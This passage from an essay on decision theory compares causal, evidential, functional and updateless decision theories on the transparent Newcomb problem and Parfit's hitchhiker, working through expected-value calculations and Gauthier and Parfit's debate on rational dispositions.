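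In this example the agent would lose nothing by reading the note and ignoring it. Ahmed and Salow propose a replacement for Good's theorem that explains why. They argue that a rational agent will make his act depend on the true answer to a question whenever he can freely do so. This includes what they call vacuous dependence, where he does the same thing whatever the answer is. Looking first is worthwhile only if it gives him that freedom. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with full freedom to match his acts to what he observes could choose to one-box whatever he sees. A follower of EDT gives up that option by looking, because he can't ignore the money once he has seen it.

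Their diagnosis weakens the value-of-information argument as an independent reason to leave the thousand. An evidential agent avoids looking because he will act on what he sees, and whether he should act on it is the question at issue in the transparent problem. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument has force because agents who one-box win more. They add that a follower of functional decision theory never assigns negative value to information, but this can't hold for every predictor. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor puts $2 in a white box if she expects the agent not to look out of the window, and $1 in a black box if she expects him to look. Any agent who takes her reliability into account should not look, even if he can ignore what he sees.

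David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) defends the charge but argues that Newcomb's original problem doesn't establish it, since functional decision theory also recommends taking only one box there, without any ostrich-like reasoning.

### Binding oneself before looking

An agent who chooses acts one at a time can still collect the million if an earlier act changes his later choice. Everitt and colleagues consider a contract that costs $300,000 and makes the signer pay $2,000 if he two-boxes. Before subtracting the cost of signing, a signer who sees a full box gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $999,000 for taking both. Because of the penalty, he takes only one box under both causal and evidential decision theory.

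In their example, box B is opaque and the contract to one-box costs $300,000. Only the follower of CDT wants it, because he expects $700,000 if he signs and one-boxes, but $501,000 if he refuses and takes both boxes. The follower of EDT expects to one-box anyway, so he has no reason to pay. If the boxes are transparent, the follower of EDT also needs the contract, because he would otherwise take both boxes on seeing the million. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the contract binds him to one-box when he sees that box B is full, while he still takes both when it is empty. His expected payoff then rises from $11,000 to $990,010, so the contract is worth up to $979,010 to him.

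The two theories differ on how late someone can have reason to sign. A follower of CDT signs only before the predictor makes her forecast, because only then can his signature influence it. A follower of EDT can still have reason to sign after the forecast if he hasn't looked into the box and the predictor foresaw whether he would sign. His signature is then good evidence that she filled the box. Once he has seen the million, he no longer has reason to sign.

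Such a remedy requires foresight and a means of binding oneself. An agent who first hears of the game while looking at two full boxes is too late to use it, and a traveller in the desert with no enforceable contract to offer cannot use it either. Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that making a special arrangement for each new problem is inelegant and expensive. Even where the remedy works, the signer leaves the thousand because of a penalty that is not part of the original problem. This leaves open whether someone who never signed should act as though he had.

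### Doubting which agent one is

A second repair needs no preparation. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent in front of a full box. The simulated agent has the same experience as a real agent who sees a full box, so anyone having that experience may wonder which of the two he is. If he is the simulation, his taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box, and CDT counts this because it is an ordinary effect of his act.

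The post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses this idea to argue for one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem, with an agent who thinks it 50% likely that he is the simulation. The argument carries over to the transparent problem. Let s be the agent's probability that he is the simulation, and suppose for now that a simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. Suppose also that the real agent would one-box on seeing a full box and take both on finding box B empty. The dollars that the agent cares about are then as follows:

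| | He is the simulation | He is the real agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The causal values of the two acts are:

One box: $1,000,000

Both boxes: s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − s × $1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more than taking both boxes if s exceeds 0.001. Other assumptions about what the real agent would do barely change this threshold. When s is 0.5, taking both boxes is worth only $501,000.

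If the predictor runs such a simulation, the agent should probably put s far above 0.001. An agent who would one-box sees a full box once in the simulation and nearly always once in reality, which suggests a probability of about one half. An agent who would take both boxes nearly always finds the real box empty, so if he sees a million dollars, he should conclude that he is almost certainly the simulation. An agent who is unsure how the predictor works reaches the 0.001 threshold if he assigns a chance of about 1 in 500 that she simulates him, and even odds that he is the simulation if she does.

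The repair also depends on what the simulated agent wants. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that he would act for the real agent's benefit, and concedes that this assumption may be where the theory fails. If he is equally likely to be simulated or real, he only has to value each of the real agent's dollars at a little over a fifth of a cent of his own simulated money. But if he cares only about what he himself receives, he takes both boxes, because doing so gains him $1,000 whether he is simulated or real.

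It also fails if the agent can tell that he is not a simulation. If the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it empty, it only needs to simulate him in front of an empty box. A CDT agent who sees a full box can then infer that he is real, so he takes both boxes.

A more common problem will be that the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. She might rely on the agent's record, or know that he follows CDT and work out on paper what CDT recommends. *notes on can you control the past* describes a predictor called Omicron, who can't work out what a person would draw but can easily work out whether he will one-box. Her forecast may involve his reasoning about boxes, but it contains nobody who has felt the wind on his face, so a person who remembers the wind can be confident that he is not inside the forecast. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is similar,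 since she can read a nervous man's expression without creating a second man who believes that he has reached the city.

Two predictors with the same fill rule and accuracy pay each policy the same amount on average, however they make their predictions. But a CDT follower who accepts the simulation argument will leave the thousand if he thinks the predictor simulates him and take it if he is sure she doesn't. A predictor like Omicron can foresee this too, so she leaves box B empty for him.

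## How policy-level theories reach the opposite answer

An agent who ranks policies by what they earn on average picks the best one and does what it prescribes for whatever he has seen. He doesn't have to wonder whether he is a simulation or sign a contract in advance. If the predictor fills box B for agents who would one-box on seeing it full, he takes only box B when he sees it full and leaves the thousand. By the same reasoning, the traveller pays the driver once he is in the city.

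Discussions of this reasoning often treat three separate ideas as one, but an agent can leave the visible thousand without accepting all three. The first is to rank policies instead of acts. The second is to be updateless, which means ranking options without conditioning on the current observation. The third is to count logical dependence as well as causal dependence, on the grounds that a predictor who works through the agent's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as the agent, although neither causes the other to reach it.

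### Weighing what he might have seen

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a policy has the following value:

Value = P(full | policy) × payoff on full + P(empty | policy) × payoff on empty

With the rule about full boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this gives the $990,010 already calculated for one-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one. For always two-boxing it gives:

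0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who updates on seeing the million drops the terms for the empty box and gives the full box a probability of one under both policies. He then compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. An updateless agent keeps the original probabilities. He gives the $1,001,000 a weight of only 1%, because agents who would take both boxes rarely find the million.

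In most decisions the two methods agree. If the chance of each observation is the same under every policy, and the payoff after an observation depends only on the act, the best policy assigns the best act to each observation, and an agent who updates will pick the same acts. The methods give different answers when someone forecasts the agent's response to an observation and uses the forecast to decide whether the agent will make that observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent who chooses policies can always choose to behave like one who updates, but the reverse isn't true.

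An updateless agent can still act on what it learns. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests otherwise. He imagines someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tastes both, and finds that he prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that the person's original beliefs still tell in favour of choosing avocado. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in the comments below the critique, replies that a policy can make the choice depend on the tasting. Suppose the person was 60% confident that he would prefer avocado. By his original beliefs, always choosing avocado gives him his favourite 60% of the time, while choosing whichever he prefers after tasting gives it to him every time.

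### How accurate the predictor must be

Let p be the predictor's accuracy. Leaving the thousand on seeing the million, and taking it otherwise, is better than always two-boxing if:

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 > p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

Collecting the terms in p gives 1,999,000 × p > 1,000,000, so the break-even accuracy is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. This is slightly below the 50.05% for one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem, because here the agent gives up the thousand only when he gets the million.

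The threshold is low because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000. If box A held $500,000, the predictor would need to be about 67% accurate.

For the hitchhiker, it helps to allow the driver to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Let r₁ be the chance that she rescues a traveller who would pay, and r₀ the chance that she rescues one who would refuse. Let V be the value of being rescued and c the price, and count death as zero. A payer can expect r₁ × (V − c) and a refuser r₀ × V. Paying is the better policy if:

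(r₁ − r₀) × V > r₁ × c

The left side is the traveller's expected gain from a better chance of rescue. The right side is his expected payment, given that he pays only if she rescues him. With V at $1,000,000, c at $1,000, and a driver who is right 99% of the time about both kinds of traveller, the left side is $980,000 and the right side $990. The policy of paying is worth $979,010 more than the policy of refusing, the same difference as in the transparent Newcomb problem.

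If the driver rescues half of the payers, paying is the better policy as long as she rescues fewer than 49.95% of the refusers. But if she rescues both groups at the same rate, the left side is zero and the policy-level traveller keeps his money. He doesn't pay out of gratitude. If the driver is 99% accurate and the rescue is worth $1,000,000, he would agree to pay up to about $989,899, and would hand it over once he was safe.

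### What the calculation requires

MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories, sorted by whether the agent conditions on his observation and by whether he counts evidential, causal or logical dependence. Besides the two Newcomb problems, they use the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who reason identically each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

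| Theory | What the agent ranks | Dependence he counts | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Acts, given the observation | Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Acts, given the observation | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Acts, given the observation | Logical | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
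| Updateless EDT | Policies, without the observation | Evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Policies, without the observation | Causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Policies, without the observation | Logical | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent problem, agents take both boxes if they condition on the observation and only one if they don't. Whether they consider logical dependence or only causal dependence makes no difference. A follower of updateful FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues believe nobody had described before, considers logical dependence and still takes both. A follower of updateless CDT considers only causal dependence and takes one. The distinction does matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's policy has no physical effect on his twin's.

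The table's updateless agents both set aside what they observe and rank policies instead of single acts. MacDermott and colleagues say that both changes are necessary. An agent who ranks policies but still conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes, because every policy that two-boxes on a full box then earns $1,001,000 and every policy that one-boxes on it earns $1,000,000. A follower of CDT who sets the observation aside but still ranks single acts is back in Newcomb's original problem, where he also takes both boxes. But they add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on what he sees would act differently if he ranked policies instead of acts, so they prefer the name "updateless" to "policy selection".

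Updateless CDT recommends leaving the thousand because an agent's policy, unlike his act, can exist before the forecast and be one of its causes. MacDermott and colleagues describe how experimenters could estimate the relevant probabilities. For ordinary CDT, they would find agents similar to the one deciding and assign each an act at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Her forecasts would then be unrelated to the acts. For updateless CDT, they would randomly assign decision rules instead. If the predictor examines the agents after they have received their rules, those who would leave the thousand will usually find box B full.

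The result for updateless CDT depends on the order of events. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has a copy of an AI system's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay. Changing the system's policy now has no physical effect on the old copy she studies, so an updateless follower of CDT still pays. For the same reason, he would take both transparent boxes if the predictor had based her forecast on an old copy of him. The table's entry for updateless CDT therefore assumes that the forecast is an effect of the agent's policy. When the forecast is based on an old copy, an updateless agent leaves the thousand only if his theory also takes account of evidential or logical dependence.

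### Dai's theory and Meacham's

The computer scientist Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 blog post. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as combining two ideas. The agent picks the best mapping from observations to acts before he updates on anything, and he treats his choice as the output of an algorithm that may also run elsewhere, so when he considers a different choice, he supposes that every copy makes it too. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing whole policies to Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant the theory to be evidential, but they think its treatment of dependence is closer to FDT's.

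Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) also ranks policies, but it doesn't need algorithms or copies. Meacham puts it forward while arguing against the Binding Principle, which excuses a decision theory for bad results that arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. His agent does what he would have bound himself to do at the outset. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, desires and available acts that the agent might have. Its value is:

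Value of strategy s = Σ P₀(w : s) × U₀(w)

P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and w ranges over the ways the world might be. The colon can stand for evidential or causal dependence, so the theory has two versions. Meacham says the evidential version recommends one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. The causal version can't recommend it if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, since his strategy could not then affect what she did.

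The agent doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan to follow this rule. What he has learned still affects his actions, because the strategy takes his current beliefs as an input. His initial beliefs determine only which strategy is best.

But it is not obvious which beliefs should count as initial. Meacham thinks using the first beliefs a person ever had would be arbitrary. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the probabilities someone with no evidence ought to have, and he also considers the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the agent's situation. The choice can change the answer. In one of Meacham's examples, an agent's first beliefs already include the contents of the boxes. If the agent starts from those beliefs, he takes both boxes, because that earns $1,000 more than taking one. He can have reason to one-box if he starts from ur-priors instead, because the contents are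 then still uncertain.

Dai's theory faces the same question, since any updateless agent needs a set of probabilities from which to judge policies. The two theories differ more in how they handle other agents. Dai's agent coordinates with others who run the same algorithm. Meacham's basic rule coordinates only one agent's choices at different times, but in a footnote he sketches a "global" version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and ranks these assignments as wholes.

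### Functional decision theory, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, an observer can be nearly certain that the other will too, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the same sum. They call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

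Under FDT, the agent treats his decision as the output of a function that takes his beliefs, goals and observations as inputs. A good predictor works out the same output, or something close to it, so when he considers taking both boxes, he doesn't hold the predictor's forecast fixed. To Yudkowsky and Soares, holding it fixed would be like supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

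In the transparent problem, the agent's picture of the world contains two relevant outputs of his function, one for seeing a full box and one for seeing an empty box. The predictor's forecast depends on the output for a full box, and she fills box B or leaves it empty based on that forecast. The contents of box B then determine which output he acts on.

A follower of FDT who sees the million uses that observation to identify which output he is computing. He then compares his options by varying that output, without conditioning on box B being full.

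He first supposes that his function returns "one-box" for a full box. The predictor then fills the box with probability 0.99, and he leaves the thousand. Otherwise the box is empty, and what he gets depends on the other output. Let q be the probability he gives to taking both boxes on finding box B empty:

One-box on full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10

He then supposes that his function returns "two-box" for a full box. The predictor now fills it with probability only 0.01:

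Two-box on full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990

One-boxing is ahead by at least $979,010 whatever q is. He takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, because the forecast doesn't depend on his output for an empty box. So q is one, and the totals are the $990,010 and $11,000 calculated earlier.

The agent therefore sees a million dollars in the box while imagining that, if he took both boxes, he would probably see an empty one. He doesn't believe that the box is empty or that his choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper that the agent uses to rank his options and then throws away.

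FDT in this form varies one output at a time rather than ranking whole policies. Suppose the predictor fills box B only for agents who would one-box whatever they saw, as in Meacham's version. If an agent expects to take both boxes when box B is empty, planning to one-box when it is full lowers his average from $11,000 to $10,990. If he expects to take both when it is full, planning to one-box when it is empty lowers his average from $11,000 to $10,010. Since either change alone makes him worse off, he stays with two-boxing, although changing both outputs would raise his average to $990,000. An agent who compares whole policies would one-box in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents.

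### Supposing that mathematics were different

If the agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, only one output is possible. When he supposes that he does something else, his supposition is as false as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

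In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz doubts that there is a workable account of what would be true if FDT gave a different recommendation. Mathematicians reason from impossible assumptions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

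Schwarz has a related worry that the supposition could make the agent's probabilities incoherent. An agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, or he couldn't calculate anything. But those axioms may imply that the supposition is false. He would then be certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. This also threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem James Joyce proved about expected utility extends to FDT, because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when he makes a supposition.

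It is also unclear what else an agent should change when he imagines FDT giving a different answer. If FDT recommends different acts in two problems, should he keep one answer fixed while he varies the other? Schwarz points out that if he doesn't, he may choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. MacAskill goes further, arguing that because the laws of physics rely on mathematics, a world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might have no atoms or electrons, and an agent couldn't use it to decide how many boxes to take.

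Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements, even though each statement or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also only has to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if his decision did, which people already seem to manage. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, because they don't know which of the statements are false. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a follower of FDT to be nearly certain that he will one-box, so when he considers two-boxing, he has to reason about a decision he already believes he won't make.

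Demski thinks logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, is real progress. But he says it has so far produced something closer to EDT than to FDT, and he calls the remaining difficulty grave. He also argues that the rival theories face the same difficulty. If an agent is a computer program in a world that follows mathematical laws, supposing that it acts differently also means supposing that a calculation comes out differently, even under CDT.

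Soares and Fallenstein describe one version that doesn't rely on an intuitive picture of altered mathematics. An idealized program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some policy would lead to each one. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, no policy earns $1,001,000, but the program could prove that leaving the thousand when it sees the million earns $1,000,000.

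As long as the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, the program can't prove that it won't adopt a given policy, so false assumptions don't cause trouble here. If it had such a proof, it could also prove that adopting the policy would lead to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. It would then adopt the policy and contradict its own proof. This argument doesn't hold when the same method evaluates a different program. For example, the method can prove that a program that always outputs "Low" never outputs "Medium", and it may then conclude that "Medium" would have been the best choice.

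The method also requires determining whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general. It also looks for policies that guarantee an outcome, and when the predictor is right only 99% of the time, no policy guarantees either the million or an empty box. The method in this form therefore doesn't cover the standard version of either problem.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, in which the agent asks what would happen if he were the kind of agent who chooses a given option in this problem. Such agents are possible, so the supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea, in which an agent imagines using a different decision function. They argue that he would also have to imagine the predictor treating his actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings the impossibility back. But the agent could imagine that he had been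 a different kind of agent from the start and that the predictor had examined that agent. In the hitchhiker problem, this means comparing how travellers who would pay and travellers who would refuse usually fare, which r₁ and r₀ record.

The objection about impossible suppositions therefore does not apply to everyone who leaves the thousand. A follower of updateless EDT needs only ordinary probabilities about what happens to agents with different policies. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. As far as they can tell, the two recommend different acts only in problems that many philosophers consider poorly defined. One is the smoking lesion, in which a hidden condition causes people both to enjoy smoking and to develop cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to smoke in that case and one-box in Newcomb's problem, and they introduced logical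 dependence to distinguish the two problems.

### Predictors who don't reason as the agent does

That distinction raises a different difficulty, because a predictor can forecast a choice without using anything like the agent's reasoning. In MacAskill's examples, she might ask only where people come from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or she might have painted box A green, knowing that this is his favourite colour and that he will find the box hard to leave behind. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should treat such forecasts as mere correlations and take both boxes. MacAskill argues that most predictors would rely on methods like these, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

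*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives a broader account of dependence. In one example, Death knows where a man will be tomorrow from an appointment book, but knows nothing about how the man thinks. Levinstein and Soares argue that if the book is reliable, it lists Damascus because the man's decision procedure leads him to stay there, so the entry depends on that procedure. They accept that this doesn't cover every case. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a follower of FDT takes both boxes too.

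Demski also accepts two-boxing against some crude predictors, and adds that a prediction may depend partly on the agent's choice. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale influences how they choose. When a Scot who read it imagines choosing differently, he should perhaps imagine the other readers doing so too. That would slightly change the statistics behind the predictor's forecast, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

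The driver in the desert can be either kind of predictor. Her forecast depends on the traveller's reasoning if his face shows what he has concluded about paying, even though she doesn't reproduce that reasoning, but not if she has only noticed that men in hats usually pay. In the hat case, a follower of FDT who is wearing a hat would use the same value for r₁ and r₀ and keep his money, however much better payers do than refusers in general. A follower of updateless EDT who sets aside even the fact that he is wearing a hat would put different numbers into the same break-even formula and might pay, because his policy would be evidence about what he is wearing.

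MacAskill thinks that distinguishing forecasts from correlations leads to arbitrary jumps in FDT's advice. Suppose a physical condition makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose someone examines the condition, infers that the agent will one-box, and puts in the money. FDT presumably recommends one-boxing, although the condition still determines both the choice and the contents of the box. Many cases lie between these two, with observers who understand less and less of what they are doing, and FDT's advice must switch somewhere among them.

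Demski replies that every theory has such switches. An agent who maximizes expected utility changes his choice when one option's value rises from just below another's to just above it. This answers the objection if logical dependence comes in degrees. As the forecast came to depend less on the traveller's reasoning, r₁ and r₀ would move closer together, and he would stop paying when the two policies were almost equally good. If dependence were all or nothing, a tiny physical change could reverse a difference of nearly a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect predictor weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which supports the view that dependence comes in degrees. But Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough, so there is no agreed way to measure the degree of dependence.

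### Which algorithm is running

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator is calculating the sum and then reversing its sign. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it is running the same algorithm as the ordinary calculator, even though the machine's physical workings are the same in both cases.

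If the algorithm a physical system runs depends on how someone reads its symbols, then whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm depends on this too. A follower of FDT should then one-box under one reading and two-box under another. Many accounts of computation also let a single physical system run many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure, and he would then have to imagine the economy changing along with his choice.

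Demski agrees that this is a serious challenge, but replies that other questions also depend on what a system computes. For example, anyone who believes that the mind is a kind of computation needs such facts to decide whether an organism is suffering. If he is right, FDT shares the problem with a popular theory of mind, but his reply doesn't help a traveller determine whether the driver's thoughts match his own.

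A version of FDT proposed in 2026 requires only that the agent can relabel one system's inputs and outputs to match another's, and that he can gain something by acting on the match. Whether the two systems run the same algorithm no longer matters. The two calculators match once he adds or removes the minus sign, whatever the calculator's makers meant by it. The economy doesn't count unless someone can show how the agent could use a match with it. The agent establishes a match by ordinary means, such as examining the predictor's method or testing her. If he finds no useful match, he follows CDT.

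This version's advice depends on how the predictor works, as MacAskill said FDT's must. The agent two-boxes if the predictor asks only about his nationality, because his choice can't change where he comes from. He one-boxes if she runs a faithful simulation of him. If he can reliably tell the simulation from reality, he one-boxes in the simulation and two-boxes in real life. The proposal counts these differences as correct because what the agent can influence differs from case to case.

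The proposal makes the theory easier to apply, but a match between past inputs and outputs doesn't show that the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. The agent still has to judge that from what he knows about how the predictor works. In simple cases he can check whether the predictor uses a simulation of him or a list of surnames. If the predictor is a driver who relies on an unexplained feeling about the agent's face, the agent may have no way to tell, and the proposal then leaves him with CDT's advice to keep the money.

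## From a good commitment to a rational act

There is an argument for paying the driver that needs no view about algorithms or logical dependence. It starts from something that a follower of CDT already accepts about the traveller in the desert:

1. It is rational for him to bind himself in advance to pay.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform that act when nothing binds one to it.
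3. So it is rational for him to pay, even though nothing binds him.

Few people dispute the first premise, since an enforceable contract to pay $1,000 would raise the traveller's chance of rescue from 1% to 99%. (In the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of CDT accepts this premise only if he can bind himself before the forecast.) The dispute is over the second premise, called the transfer premise here because it transfers rationality from making the commitment to carrying it out.

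A contract changes the traveller's situation, because he then pays to avoid a penalty. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, calls this causal commitment and contrasts it with rational commitment, in which an earlier decision doesn't change the agent's options but gives him a reason to choose one of them. The argument for paying has to show why the value of causal commitment would make it rational to pay even without such a commitment.

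### Rational dispositions

Gauthier defended the transfer premise by appealing to dispositions. On the ordinary self-interest theory, S, an act is rational if it is best for the agent in expectation. As Parfit describes it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier's revision has the agent apply this test only to his dispositions, and an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that passes. Seeming trustworthy while remaining selfish would be better for the agent if it worked, but Gauthier thinks people's intentions show too often for that. He concludes that people do best to be trustworthy, so it is rational for them to keep promises even when they know that breaking them would be better for them.

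In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives a deeper reason for judging acts in this way. He imagines an objector who agrees that people should become able to give sincere assurances, but thinks it irrational for them to honour an assurance when doing so would leave them worse off. The objector argues that deliberating badly can be useful, just as holding a false belief can be.

Gauthier denies the parallel between beliefs and acts. Beliefs are judged by truth, which does not depend on how anyone reasons. The objector assumes that acts have a similarly independent standard, namely that an act should make the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this assumption. If the agent wants his life to go well, a way of deliberating serves that aim through the acts it makes possible, such as sincerely offering to pay, as well as through the acts it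 selects. Gauthier grants that the objector's position is consistent, and argues only that nobody should accept an account of rational deliberation that defeats the agent's own aim when another account does not.

### The coconut

Parfit replies that Gauthier cannot state his view in a way that supports keeping promises without also supporting disastrous acts. He considers three formulations, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if:

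- (A) one acquired it because one reasonably believed that it would make one's life go better;
- (B) one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better;
- (C) one has reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better.

He tests them on a case he calls Your Fatal Threat. Parfit and a companion are alone on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. The companion always carries out threats and hopes to make Parfit a slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both to pieces unless Parfit hands over a coconut.

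Parfit had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, so under (A) it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this. He also objected to making an exception for disasters, since any exception might have made the disposition less useful in advance. Parfit adds that if threat-ignoring may have exceptions, trustworthiness may have them too, and then Gauthier could no longer show that every promise is worth keeping even when keeping it leaves us worse off.

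Gauthier later moved to (B). Once the companion makes the fatal threat, Parfit can see that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, so (B) gives him no reason to stick to it. Parfit then changes the story so that he would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. In this version, the disposition has made his life go better on the whole, and (B) supports keeping the coconut. To rule out the reply that death is better than slavery, he adds that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Even on Gauthier's view, it would now be rational for Parfit to try to lose the disposition. Parfit cannot see why it must be rational to act on a disposition that it would be irrational to keep.

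Under (C), Parfit may hand over the coconut, because ignoring threats no longer does him any good. But (C) also removes the case for keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, being trustworthy usually helps only if they are negotiating another one. A person who could break a promise secretly and quickly would do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break it.

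Parfit does not return to the hitchhiker here, but the formulations have clear consequences for a traveller who made himself trustworthy in order to get home:

| Formulation | Traveller in the city | Fatal threat | Fatal threat, if ignoring threats once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Pay | Keep the coconut and die | Keep the coconut and die |
| (B) | Pay | Hand over the coconut | Keep the coconut and die |
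| (C) | Keep the money | Hand over the coconut | Hand over the coconut |

Gauthier needs a formulation that supports paying the driver and handing over the coconut in both versions of the threat. None of these does.

He might reply that a trustworthy person cannot help paying, so it can't be rational for that person to do anything else. Parfit rejects this because a threat-ignorer may be equally unable to hand over the coconut, and that inability would not make his death rational. In the sense that matters for rationality, people could have acted otherwise if nothing but their own desires and dispositions stopped them.

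### The robber

In a second example, which Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to start killing Parfit's children unless he unlocks his safe. Giving in would be risky too, since the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and that Parfit can't call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone. While the drug lasts, Parfit beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

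Gauthier answers that these acts are good for Parfit because they convince the robber that Parfit is insane. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, but it still comes from a disposition that is in Parfit's interest, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit finds that very hard to believe. He notes that even Hume required a rational agent to try to achieve his aims, whereas the drugged man tries to frustrate them.

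The robber case is a strong objection to judging acts by the dispositions they come from, but a much weaker one to paying the driver. The robber responds to the insanity and doesn't care about the manuscripts, so burning them is a side effect. An agent who ranks complete policies would prefer to ignore the threat and leave the manuscripts alone, and has no reason to burn them unless the robber's behaviour depends on his doing so. The driver, by contrast, forecasts the payment itself, so a traveller can't have a policy that gets him rescued by an accurate driver but leaves out paying.

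Parfit's more general point does apply to the hitchhiker. Gauthier had argued that if a policy is rational, the acts necessary to it can't be irrational. Parfit replies that only the intention or disposition is necessary to the policy's success, and that the acts are its unwelcome results. That is true of the traveller if "necessary" means causally necessary, since handing over $1,000 in the city doesn't help get him there. To resist Parfit's conclusion, a defender of paying has to say that an accurate forecast connects the act to the rescue in some other way that matters to rational choice. The theories of policy-level choice supply such a connection, but the transfer premise alone doesn't.

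### When a theory recommends its rival

Gauthier originally argued for his view, which Parfit calls G, from the standard self-interest theory, S. People would do better if they believed G, so S implies that they should come to believe it. Gauthier concluded that G is the true theory. But Shelly Kagan pointed out that if S is true, G is false, because the two are incompatible. If S is false, the fact that it implies people should believe G is no evidence for G.

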